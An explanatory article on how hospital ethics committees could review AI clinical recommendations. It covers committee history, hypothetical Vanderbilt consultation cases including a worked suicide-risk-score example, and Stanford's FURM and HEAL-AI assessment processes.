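# Ethics committee review of AI recommendations in hospitals

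## What hospital ethics committees do and which AI recommendations they could review

A clinical ethics committee is a group of clinicians, ethicists and lay members that advises on ethical problems in patient care, such as whether to stop a ventilator, who decides for an unconscious patient, and what to do when relatives and doctors disagree. Hospitals now also use AI systems that produce recommendations about individual patients, such as alerts, risk scores, diagnoses and treatment proposals. Some of these raise the same problems, so a hospital could ask its ethics committee to review them, either at fixed intervals (scheduled review) or after an event such as patient harm, a complaint or a software update (triggered review). No published study appears to have compared patients' outcomes with and without such review, so the case for it rests mostly on evidence from related practices.

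### Origins and spread

Before American hospitals had general ethics committees, they had committees that made particular kinds of ethical decisions. *Hospital/clinical ethics committees' notion*, a literature review by Hajibabaee, Joolaee and colleagues (2016), describes panels that ruled on abortions in the 1960s and later panels that decided which patients got scarce dialysis machines. The idea of a general ethics committee became widely known through the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in New Jersey who was on a ventilator in a persistent vegetative state. Her father went to court for authority to have the ventilator removed, and the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 1976.

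In the Quinlan case, the court asked the hospital's ethics committee to check a prognosis. If Quinlan's doctors concluded that she had no reasonable possibility of regaining consciousness, and the committee agreed, the doctors could withdraw the ventilator without legal liability. Many accounts, including *It’s Worth What You Can Sell It for*, read the ruling more broadly, as an instruction to hospitals to set up committees that would resolve hard cases before they reached a judge. Critics pointed out that the court had described a prognosis committee. Its task of checking a forecast about one patient is close to what a committee would do with an AI mortality score today.

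In 1983 only 1% of US hospitals had an ethics committee, according to *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (2016), an editorial in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. Hajibabaee and colleagues put the share above 90% by 2001. Accreditation helped drive this growth. From 1992 the Joint Commission, the private body that accredits most American hospitals, required a "mechanism" for handling ethical conflict in patient care, though it has never required a committee. Relias Media's *The Joint Commission’s Updated Ethics Standards Spark Debate* reported that the commission retired the requirement in February 2023 and restored it that August. The commission's 2026 standards still require "a process that allows staff, patients, and families to address ethical issues", although the overhaul that produced them removed 714 other requirements, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission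 to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*. The Joint Commission (2025) has separately announced a partnership to develop guidance on AI.

Spain's first hospital ethics committee opened in Barcelona in 1981, according to *The role of ethics consultants in healthcare*. In Canada, national surveys found committees in 18% of hospitals in 1984 and 58% in 1989. Every hospital trust in Norway has at least one, but few Polish hospitals have any. Hajibabaee and colleagues note that in some developing countries the committee exists only as a name on a list.

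### Consultation, policy and education

Ethics committees usually advise on individual patients' cases (ethics consultation), help write and revise hospital policies on matters such as resuscitation, and teach staff.

Consultation is the best documented of these. For *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals in 2017 and 2018, and 462 took part. They estimated that 86.3% of US general hospitals had a consultation service. In every hospital with an active service, anyone involved in a case could request a consultation. The consultants typically read the patient's record and talked with the clinical staff, and somewhat less often with the patient or family. A small team did the work in most hospitals; only 16.3% generally brought cases to the full committee. In 46.3% of cases the consultants recommended a single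 best course, and in 49.6% they described a range of acceptable ones.

The median ethics service handled three cases in a year, and 14% of services handled none. At hospitals with 500 beds or more, the median was 32.

Danis, Fox and colleagues (2021) used the same survey to examine the other two tasks in *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*. They found that 77% of hospitals made their ethics programme responsible for teaching all staff, and that programmes more often reviewed existing policies than developed new ones. Respondents most often named a shortage of resources as their greatest challenge, which matters for any plan to give these programmes more work.

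The American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics calls for ethics committees to include members with diverse expertise and at least one community representative. Most people who perform consultations come from the bedside professions. Fox and colleagues found that, on average across services, 24% were physicians, 23% nurses, 10.9% social workers, 9.6% chaplains, 4.1% lay people and 2% professional ethicists. They reported no separate category for statisticians or software specialists.

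An ethics committee's advice is usually not binding. The American Medical Association describes committees as advisers and educators whose recommendations patients and doctors may decline, though it asks doctors who decline to explain why. Some laws still give committees a formal role. In Colorado, when a person deciding on a patient's behalf asks for help, the facility's committee must provide it (Pope, 2011).

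### Research ethics committees and AI governance committees

A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, approves and oversees studies on human subjects. A study cannot start without its approval, so unlike a clinical ethics committee, it can stop what it reviews. An AI governance committee, such as the standing committee at University of Wisconsin Health, approves, monitors and retires a hospital's AI tools. It usually considers a tool's use across all patients, while an ethics consultation concerns one patient's care.

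In practice, one committee may do both clinical and research work. A 1994 Belgian law gave a single local committee both duties, and Hajibabaee and colleagues found that 49% of committees in Croatia mainly analysed research protocols. In American hospitals, the work tends to be split among separate bodies. Danis and colleagues describe ethics committees, compliance offices and review boards that work in relative isolation, and only 40.7% of the ethics programmes they surveyed had a representative on other hospital committees. A single AI tool can concern all of these bodies, because a study may test it, a governance committee may approve it, and months later a family may dispute what it recommended. Unless these bodies have agreed who refers what to whom, the ethics committee may never hear of the dispute, or may hear of it but lack the tool's records.

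### Four kinds of AI recommendation

A deterioration alert warns that a patient on a ward may soon become critically ill. The software recalculates a score from the patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse by phone when the score crosses a threshold. The nurse has to act before an ethics committee could examine the alert, so the committee can only review the threshold in advance or the alerts afterwards.

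A mortality score leaves more time for committee review. Suppose a program estimates that a woman with heart failure has a 70% risk of dying within a year, and the hospital uses that score to prompt her doctor to ask what care she would want near the end of her life. A committee may accept the prediction but object to using it to prompt that conversation.

An image-reading program, for example, marks a possible collapsed lung on a chest X-ray and moves the X-ray to the top of the radiologist's queue. The patients at risk include those whose X-rays the program did not mark, because they now wait longer.

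A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write answers in prose, can propose treatments. For example, a doctor can describe a pregnant patient with a urinary infection and get back the name of an antibiotic, a dose and a paragraph of reasons. The same question may get a different answer the next day, so anyone reviewing the proposal later needs the stored question and reply, not only the name of the model.

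### Why good average accuracy does not settle the matter

A hospital might use a mortality score that is well calibrated by the usual standard, meaning that about 80% of patients who score 80% die within the stated period. A 58-year-old woman with a muscle-wasting disease, who has lived at home on a ventilator for years, comes in with pneumonia. Her score is 80%, which under the hospital's protocol prompts a suggestion of comfort care instead of intensive care. She has told her doctors that she likes her life and wants full treatment.

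The score may be wrong about her even though it is right on average. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 80%, and 50 of them are long-term ventilator users like her. If 21 of those 50 die and 779 of the other 950 do, the total is 800 deaths, so the score looks perfectly calibrated even though the true risk in her group is 42%. The score could also be too high because hospitals used to withhold intensive care from such patients, and the resulting deaths were in the data from which the program learned.

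Even if better data confirm the 80%, the suggestion is still ethically wrong for her, because going from "will probably die" to "should not have intensive care" requires a judgement about which chances are worth taking, and that judgement is hers. Accuracy statistics don't measure whether a chance is worth taking, so if she gets the treatment she wants and dies four months later, the program's record will show only that its prediction was correct.

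German doctors raised this worry about a related kind of tool. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, asked 400 anaesthesiologists and internists about an imagined program that would predict what treatment an incapacitated patient would have wanted. One respondent feared discrimination against disabled people, who often report a good quality of life and want maximum therapy even though healthy people cannot imagine living as they do. Another wrote that statistical programs risk "only depicting the peak of the Gaussian distribution", that is, the typical patient. These opinions about a hypothetical product don't show how often real tools fail this way, but they identify a failure that an accuracy test would miss.

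### What a committee can review

Before anyone uses the tool, the committee can ask whose records the developers trained it on, what action follows from each output, and whether patients will know about it. In the example above, an attentive member could have questioned the link between the score and comfort care without seeing any patients. But the committee cannot yet see how staff will respond to the output when they are tired at night.

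Once the tool is running, the committee can examine a sample of its recommendations, say fifty from the past three months, each with the patient's record and a note of whether the clinician followed or overrode it. This can reveal patterns, such as advice that repeatedly fails the same group of patients. But if 1% of recommendations are seriously wrong, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of containing one of them (1 − 0.99^50), and it takes about 300 to raise the chance to 95%. A committee that meets for an hour will probably have to choose cases deliberately instead, such as those where the clinician overrode the tool or the patient has a disability.

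A committee can also review a single contested or harmful recommendation, much as it would in an ordinary ethics consultation. Members can hear from the patient, the family and the clinicians, and examine the case in more depth than a sample allows. But such cases arrive only when somebody objects or notices a harm. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence should have prevailed, makes such requests less likely. If everyone accepts bad advice, nobody asks for a review. The median American ethics service handles three consultations a year from all causes, so a typical service that waited for requests would see very few AI cases. Sampling most needs a schedule, and the consultation model offers no ready template for it.

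### What would count as safer

To say that review improves safety is to claim that patients fare better with it than they would have without it. A hospital could test the claim on four measures:

- harms: injuries or deaths to which an AI recommendation contributed, whether staff followed it or overrode it, and also treatment given or withheld against the patient's wishes
- near misses: errors that could have harmed a patient but did not
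- errors caught: the share of wrong recommendations that someone stopped before they affected care
- time to correction: the days between the first wrong recommendation of a given kind and a change to the tool, its threshold or the ward's practice

Near misses, errors caught, harms and time to correction each need a denominator, such as 1,000 recommendations, and a comparison with an earlier period or with similar wards that have no review. Near misses are the most misleading of the four, because reports of them often rise when staff start to look for them. Counts of errors caught have a similar weakness unless independent reviewers check a set of records to find out how many errors there were. Harms matter most but are hopefully rare. A hospital that averages four AI-related harms a year would see two or fewer in about one year out of four by chance alone, so a single good year is weak evidence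 of improvement. Time to correction is easier for one hospital to track, but a fast correction protects patients only if the change is right.

The number of consultations doesn't measure how well an ethics service works. Fox and colleagues report that some services have used it as a stand-in for quality, but a rising number can equally mean more conflict, more errors or better publicity. Between 2000 and 2018, the estimated number of case consultations in American hospitals rose from 35,000 to 68,000 a year, while the share of hospitals that formally evaluated their ethics service fell from 28% to 19.1%.

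Satisfaction ratings are no better a guide, because they come from the people who took part. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of reported outcomes, includes a study at a Nashville hospital in which 37 of the 88 responses came from ethicists assessing consultations they had taken part in. Nurses and doctors may well rate a discussion of an AI alert as useful even if nobody has changed the threshold that caused the problem, and the ratings leave out the patients whom the alert missed.

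## Vanderbilt: ethics consultation on request

The least demanding way for an ethics committee to review AI recommendations is to wait until somebody asks for help with one. Benjamin Collins, a physician at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, and his co-authors Bhatia and Fanning searched for ethics consultations involving AI so they could study what the requests were about. They found no documented cases, so they wrote three hypothetical ones for their 2025 paper in the *Journal of Clinical Ethics*, *Adapting clinical ethics consultations to address ethical issues of artificial intelligence*. Collins described the search to Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*, and said that his institutions had "a fair amount of AI systems in place".

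Kusterbeck's article doesn't give the number of consultations searched or the years covered, and a finding of zero means little without them. If the search covered 320 consultations, the number that the median large American hospital handles in ten years, zero cases would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. The median hospital across all sizes handles only 30 consultations in ten years, and finding zero cases among those would be compatible with a true rate of up to nearly 10%.

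No report of a real consultation about an AI recommendation appears to have come out since. Emory University's ethics centre now lists *Artificial Intelligence Consultation* among its services, but this doesn't show that anyone has used it for a patient's case. Documented cases are scarce in the wider field too. *The evolving literature on the ethics of artificial intelligence for healthcare*, a review of 309 sources from 2020 to 2024, found that most were conceptual, although the number of empirical studies rose over the period.

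### Why there were no cases

The lack of requests may reflect few conflicts, automation bias, or both. A clinician who disagrees with an advisory output can usually ignore it without asking anyone, and if that fully explains the lack of requests, a committee loses little by waiting for them. But automation bias would also lead to few requests. The editor of the Journal of Hospital Ethics (2026) warns that complacency will grow as AI assistants get faster and succeed more often, and emergency physicians writing in ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence in the ED* (2024) worry that colleagues with a complex case will treat AI as an authority instead of consulting the literature. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they are a reason not to assume that a lack of requests means there are no problems.

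Another possibility is that AI contributes to conflicts unnoticed. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) imagines a doctor who recommends removing a patient's prostate based on an AI system's analysis and doesn't tell him about the system. If the patient later disputes the operation, the consultation request will describe a disagreement about surgery, with no mention of AI.

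Doctors may not notice AI's influence on them. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study in which clinicians made treatment decisions with AI information in front of them, participants often agreed with the information afterwards but denied that it had affected their decision. Some were probably right, but a clinician who believes this has no reason to mention the software to an ethicist. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* points out that the influence can also come earlier, when an output shapes which options the team considers or whether the team regards a patient as eligible for an operation. By the time the family objects, the discussion covers only the remaining options.

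If so, the committee already handles AI cases but treats them as ordinary ones. The consultant can easily fix this by asking at the start of every consultation whether any software produced a score, alert or proposal about the patient, and then checking the record.

Or people may settle the conflicts elsewhere, with a colleague, a department head, the AI governance committee or a lawyer. *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging* (Kusterbeck, 2024) reports on a Stanford analysis of 51 malpractice cases that alleged physical injury from AI or other software. Because the cases include other software, they aren't a count of AI disputes, but they show that some software disputes reach court. Clinicians also have reasons to avoid the ethics service. An ethicist quoted in Relias Media's *Give clinicians good reasons to call for ethics consults* says that some fear the "ethics police",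 a consultant who arrives and tells everyone what is right and wrong. When conflicts go elsewhere, the ethics committee depends on referrals from the other bodies. *Encourage Reluctant Clinicians to Contact Ethics* suggests that ethicists join other hospital committees to learn what problems clinicians face.

Collins suspects that issues "may be coming up and are just not making it into consults". A hospital could check this with modest effort by having someone who knows which AI tools it runs search the records of its last 50 consultations for outputs that bore on the disputed decision. If several turn up, AI has been involved without anyone recognising it. If none do, the hospital could check the log of overrides and complaints next. Until a hospital does this, unnoticed influence seems the best-supported explanation, though the evidence is only indirect.

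### The three hypothetical cases

In the first case, a patient with advanced cancer wants to live until a particular time. The oncologist asks an AI tool which regimen is most likely to achieve this, and the tool proposes an uncommon chemotherapy combination without indicating what information led to it. Should the oncologist offer it to the patient?

The consultant should first ask for a literature search and an opinion from another oncologist, to find out whether the proposal has support independent of the tool. If published trials back the combination, the oncologist can explain it from the trials, and the tool has done no more than a well-read colleague would. If no such evidence exists, the patient would be accepting the side effects of a treatment that nobody can give a reason for. If the team still thinks the regimen is worth offering without that evidence, it needs to tell the patient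 where the idea came from and how little supports it.

In another case, two physicians disagree about a diagnosis, and the AI system's output matches one physician's view. Collins asks whether the output is "like any other data point" or breaks the tie.

The answer depends partly on whether either physician saw the AI output before forming an opinion. Suppose two physicians disagree over two diagnoses that are initially equally likely, and each physician and the AI system is right 80% of the time. If all three reached their answers independently, the physicians' opinions cancel out, and the diagnosis the AI system chose is 80% likely. But if one physician just adopted the AI output, there are only two independent opinions, which conflict, and the probability is 50%. The consultant should therefore ask both physicians when they saw the output and what they thought before then. Assuming full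 independence is optimistic even so, because developers often train diagnostic systems on the judgements of physicians, who may share the same blind spots.

In the remaining case, an AI tool identifies a patient at high risk of suicide and recommends a psychiatric hold, which would keep him in hospital briefly against his will. His primary care physician disagrees. Hospital policy makes her responsible for the decision, and she worries about her liability if she doesn't follow the recommendation.

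### A consultation about the suicide-risk score

The four-topics approach, from Jonsen, Siegler and Winslade's textbook *Clinical Ethics*, is a common way to organise a consultation. The consultant collects information on medical indications, patient preferences, quality of life and contextual features before considering what to advise. The same four headings work for an AI recommendation, but each needs extra questions.

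| Topic | Ordinary questions | Questions that AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Medical indications | How great is the danger, and would a hold reduce it? | What does the score predict, over what period, and how accurately for patients like this one? |
| Patient preferences | Does he have decision-making capacity, and what help would he accept? | Does he know about the score, and can he correct the data behind it? |
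| Quality of life | What would a hold, or an untreated crisis, do to his life? | Will the score stay in his record and affect how others treat him? |
| Contextual features | What do the law, hospital policy and his family situation require or allow? | Who decided that this score should lead to a hold, and does fear of liability favour obeying it? |

Suppose the patient is a 41-year-old man who has come in about back pain and poor sleep. (These details, and the figures for the tool below, are invented.) He is still in the examination room when his physician calls the ethics service. There is no time to convene a committee, so one consultant takes the call and first makes sure that somebody stays with the patient and that the request doesn't delay a clinical assessment.

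The consultant then has to explore the perspectives of those involved, clarify what they need to decide and identify the ethical issues. *Ethics Consults Depend on Ability to Absorb Multiple Viewpoints* describes these as the usual first steps. Here the physician has framed the decision as whether to obey the tool, and the consultant reframes it as what this man needs today.

The physician has known the patient for nine years. When she asked him directly about suicide, he said he had no suicidal thoughts and no plan. He takes duloxetine, an antidepressant, for back pain. But his record also shows a visit to another hospital's emergency department six weeks ago, after his wife left him. The physician had not seen the record of that visit. He owns a gun. She still thinks a hold would be wrong, but she is less certain than when she called.

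Suicide-risk tools draw on demographics, earlier visits, medications and social circumstances in the health record (Psychiatric Times, 2026). The consultant asks the hospital's informatics team for the tool's version, its inputs and the results of local testing. The team replies that the score predicts a suicide attempt within 90 days. Among 10,000 patients, 20 made an attempt in that period. The tool had flagged 500 patients, including 12 of those 20.

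A flagged patient therefore had a 2.4% chance of an attempt, twelve times the average of 0.2%. That is a good reason to assess him carefully but a poor reason to detain him, because 488 of the 500 flagged patients made no attempt. The score also covers the next 90 days, whereas an emergency hold in the United States typically lasts about three. The team explains that the model produces only the score. The words "psychiatric hold" come from a rule that a hospital working group wrote, and nobody has tested whether the rule helps patients.

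**The values at stake.** Three Vanderbilt researchers, McKernan, Clayton and Walsh (2018), named the main conflict in the title of their article on AI and suicide prevention, *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*. The man could die if clinicians miss a real danger. An unnecessary hold would take away his freedom, might lose him his job, and could lead him never to answer a question about suicide honestly again. His own wishes count unless he lacks the capacity to decide, and an ethicist interviewed by Kusterbeck says many practitioners wrongly treat a psychiatric diagnosis as proof of incapacity. A high score is weaker evidence of incapacity than a diagnosis, since it doesn't measure whether he can understand and weigh his choices.

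The physician's fear of a lawsuit belongs under contextual features. It is understandable, since courts have yet to settle how to divide liability when AI contributes to an injury. That fear is a reason to get legal advice and write good notes, but it can't justify detaining someone who doesn't meet the legal standard for a hold.

The physician could start a hold, or override the recommendation and send him home with an ordinary appointment. She could also ask him to see a mental health clinician the same day, and start a hold only if that clinician finds an immediate danger.

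The consultant recommends the same-day assessment. The mental health clinician should interview the man before looking at the score, to form an independent opinion, then review the score and the record with the physician. If the assessment finds no immediate danger, the team should agree on a safety plan with him, ask whether a relative will store the gun, and call him within two days. If he refuses the assessment, the physician must decide from what she knows whether he meets the legal standard, which the score alone doesn't satisfy.

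The physician should also tell him that software flagged him. Susannah Rose and Devora Shapiro, who developed a framework for telling patients about AI, told Kusterbeck that this duty grows with the tool's autonomy, its clinical risk and how much it would change the care plan. They also consider the administrative burden of consent, which is small here. The tool has already run, so it is too late for him to consent to its use, but he can point out what it got wrong.

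According to the American Medical Association's *10.7.1 Ethics Consultations* (2022), consultation is meant to support informed, deliberative decisions by patients, families and clinicians, so the physician still decides.

The patient's notes should contain the score, the time and version, the physician's reasons for her decision, the consultant's advice and what happened next. The consultant should also send the AI governance committee a short account without the patient's name, because the rule that links a high score to a hold will produce the same problem with the next patient. The people who could change that rule would never see an ordinary ethics note, which stays in one patient's record.

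### What ethicists need to know about AI

Collins doesn't expect ethicists to become technical experts. He and his co-authors say it would help them to know:

- how to evaluate the quality of the data used to train a system
- how AI systems are evaluated before approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices
- how the hospital chose and approved the system
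- what kinds of problem AI can address, and its current limits

In the suicide-risk case, the hospital's approval process matters most because the consultant can learn from it who attached the hold to the score. FDA approval would not have answered the question, and hospitals use many risk scores that the agency has never reviewed. The list leaves out the arithmetic a consultant needs to see that "high risk" can mean 2.4%. A consultant who lacks this skill needs to be able to contact someone who has it.

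### Iserson's proposal for disputes

*Informed consent for artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (Iserson, 2023) lists seven things that emergency physicians should understand about AI before they can obtain informed consent to its use, including how to resolve disagreements between the physician and the AI system. Iserson later told Kusterbeck that ethicists should help hospitals develop a method for this. His example was to sort disputes by how confident the clinician and the AI system each are, then have another clinician or a different AI program review the result.

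He didn't explain how the sorting would work. One way would be to let a confident clinician override a low-confidence output without further review, to order more tests when both are unsure, and to save the second reviewer for disputes in which both are confident or only the AI system is. This would keep the number of reviews manageable. In the suicide-risk case, it would lead to much the same result as the consultation, since the mental health clinician is a second reviewer.

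The choice of reviewer matters, though. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* notes that a second physician knows the context but takes time and adds another subjective view, while an algorithm is quick and consistent but may miss what is particular to the patient. A second AI program trained on similar records may also repeat the first program's mistake and so appear to confirm it.

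Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, test the idea of a second human opinion on an invented case. A 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung has a history of bleeding. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinner, and the physician prefers to give none and watch the patient closely. Consulting a second physician might delay urgent treatment or add a third conflicting opinion. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma are equally critical of rules that tell clinicians always to defer to the AI system, since high accuracy doesn't make it an expert on this patient's fears and circumstances. Rules that let clinicians override it "when necessary" don't define when an override is necessary.

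They would rather treat the disagreement as information. The physician might reconsider and settle on a short course of blood thinner, which neither she nor the system had proposed. This is sensible, but it is less of a procedure than Iserson's proposal, and a tired doctor at night may need one. A hospital could use Iserson's sorting to decide who gets called, and still let the reviewer recommend something other than either original position.

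Confidence is also the wrong measure for some disputes. The reviewer in the suicide-risk case could agree with every number in the tool's output and still think that a 2.4% risk doesn't justify a hold, and a second opinion on the prediction wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

### What waiting for requests misses

All three Vanderbilt cases begin with a clinician noticing a possible problem. The oncologist finds the regimen odd, the primary care physician disagrees with the score, and the two diagnosticians disagree with each other. None begins with a physician who followed a wrong recommendation because it seemed plausible. Pozzi and colleagues criticise the debate about clinicians and AI for the same omission, because it assumes there is no problem when the two agree.

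Suppose a tool makes 50 seriously wrong recommendations in a year, and clinicians override 30 and follow 20. The 20 they follow are the most likely to hurt patients and the least likely to prompt a request for consultation. Some will be discovered later, through the conflicts that typically lead to a consultation, such as a family's complaint, or through a review of the error after a patient is harmed.

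Better publicity for the ethics service would bring in more of the 30 overridden recommendations but hardly any of the 20 that clinicians followed. To find those, the committee has to sample recommendations that clinicians followed. In the suicide-risk case, a review before the tool went into use could also have exposed the untested rule.

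## Stanford: ethicists assess a mortality prediction tool before use

Ethicists at Stanford reviewed an AI tool early enough to influence how the hospital would use it. The tool predicts which hospital patients are likely to die within a year, so that doctors can offer them advance care planning, a conversation about what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. WYSO (2022), a public radio station, reported that within 24 hours of admission, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from past records) processes more than 13,000 items from the patient's record, including age, race, diagnoses, prescriptions and doctors' notes. In one validation study, 60% of the patients it flagged died within 12 months.

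That means 40 of every 100 flagged patients were still alive after a year. This error rate is tolerable if the flag only prompts a conversation, which may be useful to the survivors too, but it would be alarming if the hospital used the flag to decide who gets intensive care. Anyone judging the tool therefore has to know how people intend to use its output.

### Looking for conflicts between values

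Danton Char, a Stanford anaesthesiologist and bioethics researcher, and his colleagues assessed the tool by interviewing people. Char's paper *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations Arising from Healthcare AI* explains why. The designers of a tool make a series of decisions, such as who will see a score, and each decision reflects what they value. Ethical problems are most likely where other groups would have decided differently, which Char calls a values collision. The ethicists therefore list everyone the tool affects, ask each group what it wants from the tool and how it would make the main design decisions, and compare the answers. Many of the conflicts are old ones that earlier work in ethics can help resolve.

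For the mortality tool, the team interviewed 17 designers, clinicians, administrators and patients. The interviewers had prepared questions but could follow up unexpected answers, and they drew the themes of their analysis from the transcripts instead of fixing them in advance. In the results, published in 2023, they identified five matters on which people disagreed:

- how to introduce the prediction into end-of-life care
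- who should receive it
- how to weigh its benefits against its harms
- whether the designers have a fiduciary duty to patients and clinicians, meaning a duty to put those people's interests first
- whether and how to protect early research on the tool from outside pressure, such as news coverage

One interviewee recalled a request to predict which patients had 24 hours or less to live. Staff could then keep those patients under observation without formally admitting them, and "if they die in Obs, they don't count as a death". The interviewee was appalled. Testing the predictions for accuracy would not have revealed this problem, because more accurate predictions would make the scheme work better.

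Patients and designers also disagreed about what to do when the prediction is right but advance care planning is inappropriate. The ventilator user described earlier presents a similar problem, since her score could be correct even though the suggestion of comfort care was wrong for her.

In response, the design team set three priorities. It would consider other ways to introduce the prediction into care, make clear that researchers had evaluated it only for identifying patients who need advance care planning, and shield the research from scrutiny until studies of outcomes were complete. Stating the purpose is weak protection against misuse, and restricting access to the score would be more effective, since anyone who can see it can still use it for something else. Shielding the research is also debatable, because it may protect an unfinished study from misleading news coverage but could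 delay the discovery of a real problem.

The design team chose the three priorities, which do not include the question of what the designers owe patients. Char's slides also list Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, as an author of both the 2018 paper on the model and the ethics study. Such close ties probably help ethicists get access and cooperation, but a hospital that copies the method should let somebody outside the design team decide which findings require action.

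Interviews can also reveal that a tool has no clear use. In another Stanford project, on AI for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), Char and his colleagues found that different clinicians faced different problems and that the hospital had no specialist response team to take charge of such a tool.

### The FURM assessment

The ethical assessment is now part of a wider procedure. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system, judges whether a proposed AI tool is fair, useful and reliable. Every AI system proposed for use there must go through this FURM assessment, which has up to three stages.

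In the first stage, the hospital's data science team decides whether the tool is worth pursuing. The people proposing it explain the problem they want to solve, and the team maps what would happen after each output. Analysts then simulate the benefits and project the costs, while ethicists interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives. The simulation matters because a good prediction helps only if someone has time to act on it. For a tool that detects blocked leg arteries, the analysts found that having nurses follow up more than three or four patients a day would add almost no benefit, because the specialist could see only two a day.

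The ethicists group their questions under seven principles: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoiding harm, and autonomy. They ask, for example, who is responsible for the tool's performance, whether staff can switch it off, and what patients should know about it.

The second stage covers how to build the tool into the hospital's computer systems and daily work, and who will own it. In the third, the team plans a silent trial, in which the tool runs without anyone seeing its output, followed by a live trial and continued monitoring.

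By the time they published, Callahan and colleagues had taken six tools through the first stage and one of them through all three.

| Proposed tool | Patients a year (approx.) | Needs outside funding? | Example of an ethical concern | Moved to implementation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for blocked leg arteries | 1,400 | No | It should reduce missed cases among women and non-white patients, but most patients screened would be white | Yes |
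| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | 5,800 | No | It is unclear who will act on the scores | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | Yes | It may favour patients who already seek more care | No |
| Detecting heart attacks in the emergency department | 150 | Yes | Other patients may have less access to heart tracings | No |
| Improving documentation and billing codes | 35,000 | No | Patients may face higher bills | Yes |
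| Detecting sepsis acquired in hospital | 2,700 | Yes | Nobody has tested it in a clinical setting | No |

Callahan and colleagues do not report that any of the six failed on ethical grounds. The heart attack tool would have helped too few patients for its cost, the cancer tool required full-time nurses, and the sepsis tool's missed cases were too expensive relative to the benefit of its correct alerts. They do not say why the CT tool failed. Both tools that advanced raised ethical concerns, but they consider a project worthy if staff can monitor such concerns or fix them by changing the workflow. A committee of hospital and medical school leaders reads the reports at a monthly meeting and recommends which tools advance, so the ethicists only advise, as a clinical ethics committee does.

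The published report on the leg artery tool shows why an ethics committee needs to see the other parts of the assessment. The financial analysts expected a significant share of the hospital's margin to come from tests on patients the tool had wrongly flagged, and noted that insurers might object. In their section, the ethicists warned about extra procedures and costs but didn't mention that the hospital would profit from false alarms. An ethics committee that read only that section would miss this conflict of interest.

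### What the assessment costs

The data science team had enough staff to complete one assessment a month, with each stage counted as a separate assessment. It expected to have two under way at a time, which implies that each would take about two months. The team hoped to put three to five tools into use each year. If every tool needed all three stages, five tools would require 15 assessments, more than the 12 the team could complete in a year, even if it rejected no tools.

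This pressure may make ethical assessments less thorough. For the leg artery tool, the ethicists relied on an interview with the design leads, far less than the 17 interviews with four groups, and stated that they had not captured other people's perspectives. Designers can explain what a tool is for, but they cannot reliably say whether a patient would find it frightening or a nurse would ignore it.

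When Stanford considered using GPT-4, a language model, to draft replies to patients' messages, the team skipped the simulation and financial projections and assessed only the ethics before a pilot. A hospital with few staff could also reasonably shorten some assessments and reserve the full set of interviews for tools that affect treatment decisions.

Stanford has since set up a lab for the ethical work, the Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for Artificial Intelligence (HEAL-AI). HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes interviews that focus on where the expectations of developers, clinicians and patients differ, followed by a report with recommendations. The lab also works with volunteers from the hospital's patient and family programme, according to Stanford FSI's *Legal Risks and Rewards of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Stanford FSI's *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab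 for AI in Health Care* notes that these volunteers have given input on topics including alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws.

This partly corrects the reliance on designers, and a standing panel takes less effort than recruiting new patients for every tool. But people who volunteer to advise a hospital probably trust it more than most patients do, and have more free time. The lab's directors have also published recommendations on what health systems should tell patients about AI tools. Stanford Health Policy's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process* announced a $1 million award, which is paying for a version of the method that other hospitals could adopt. Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI* says the method should be quick and practical enough for smaller institutions, though Stanford has had grants, a law professor and a data science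 team to help with its own.

### What palliative care staff said

Kusterbeck reports that Kathryn Huber, Matthew DeCamp and their colleagues interviewed 45 palliative care providers at four academic medical centres about the same kind of tool. They found that the providers generally saw AI prognosis as a form of screening for the end of life. Screening identifies people who need a closer look, so on this view a high score should first lead to a clinician's assessment.

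From the interviews, the researchers drew four principles for using these tools:

1. **Evidence.** Use of the tool should be evidence-based. Huber notes that some models are more accurate for certain groups, such as people with cancer, so a hospital needs to know whether the training data resemble its own patients.
2. **Opportunity cost.** The hospital should consider what else its staff could do with the time. If a palliative care team can see 20 new patients a week and the tool flags 50, following the tool may displace patients whom doctors would have referred anyway.
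3. **Fairness.** Costs and benefits should be fairly distributed, which a hospital could check by comparing who gets flagged with who then gets a specialist's help.
4. **Respect for persons and their dignity.** Huber warns clinicians not to focus so much on the score that they neglect quality of life, family and spiritual needs.

Kusterbeck doesn't report how many interviewees supported each principle or explain how to choose when two conflict. Still, an ethics committee could use a single meeting to turn the four principles into questions about a proposed tool. Opportunity cost is the most useful addition, because reviewers who concentrate on the flagged patients can easily forget the patients who lose their place to them.

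### Who takes part affects what they find

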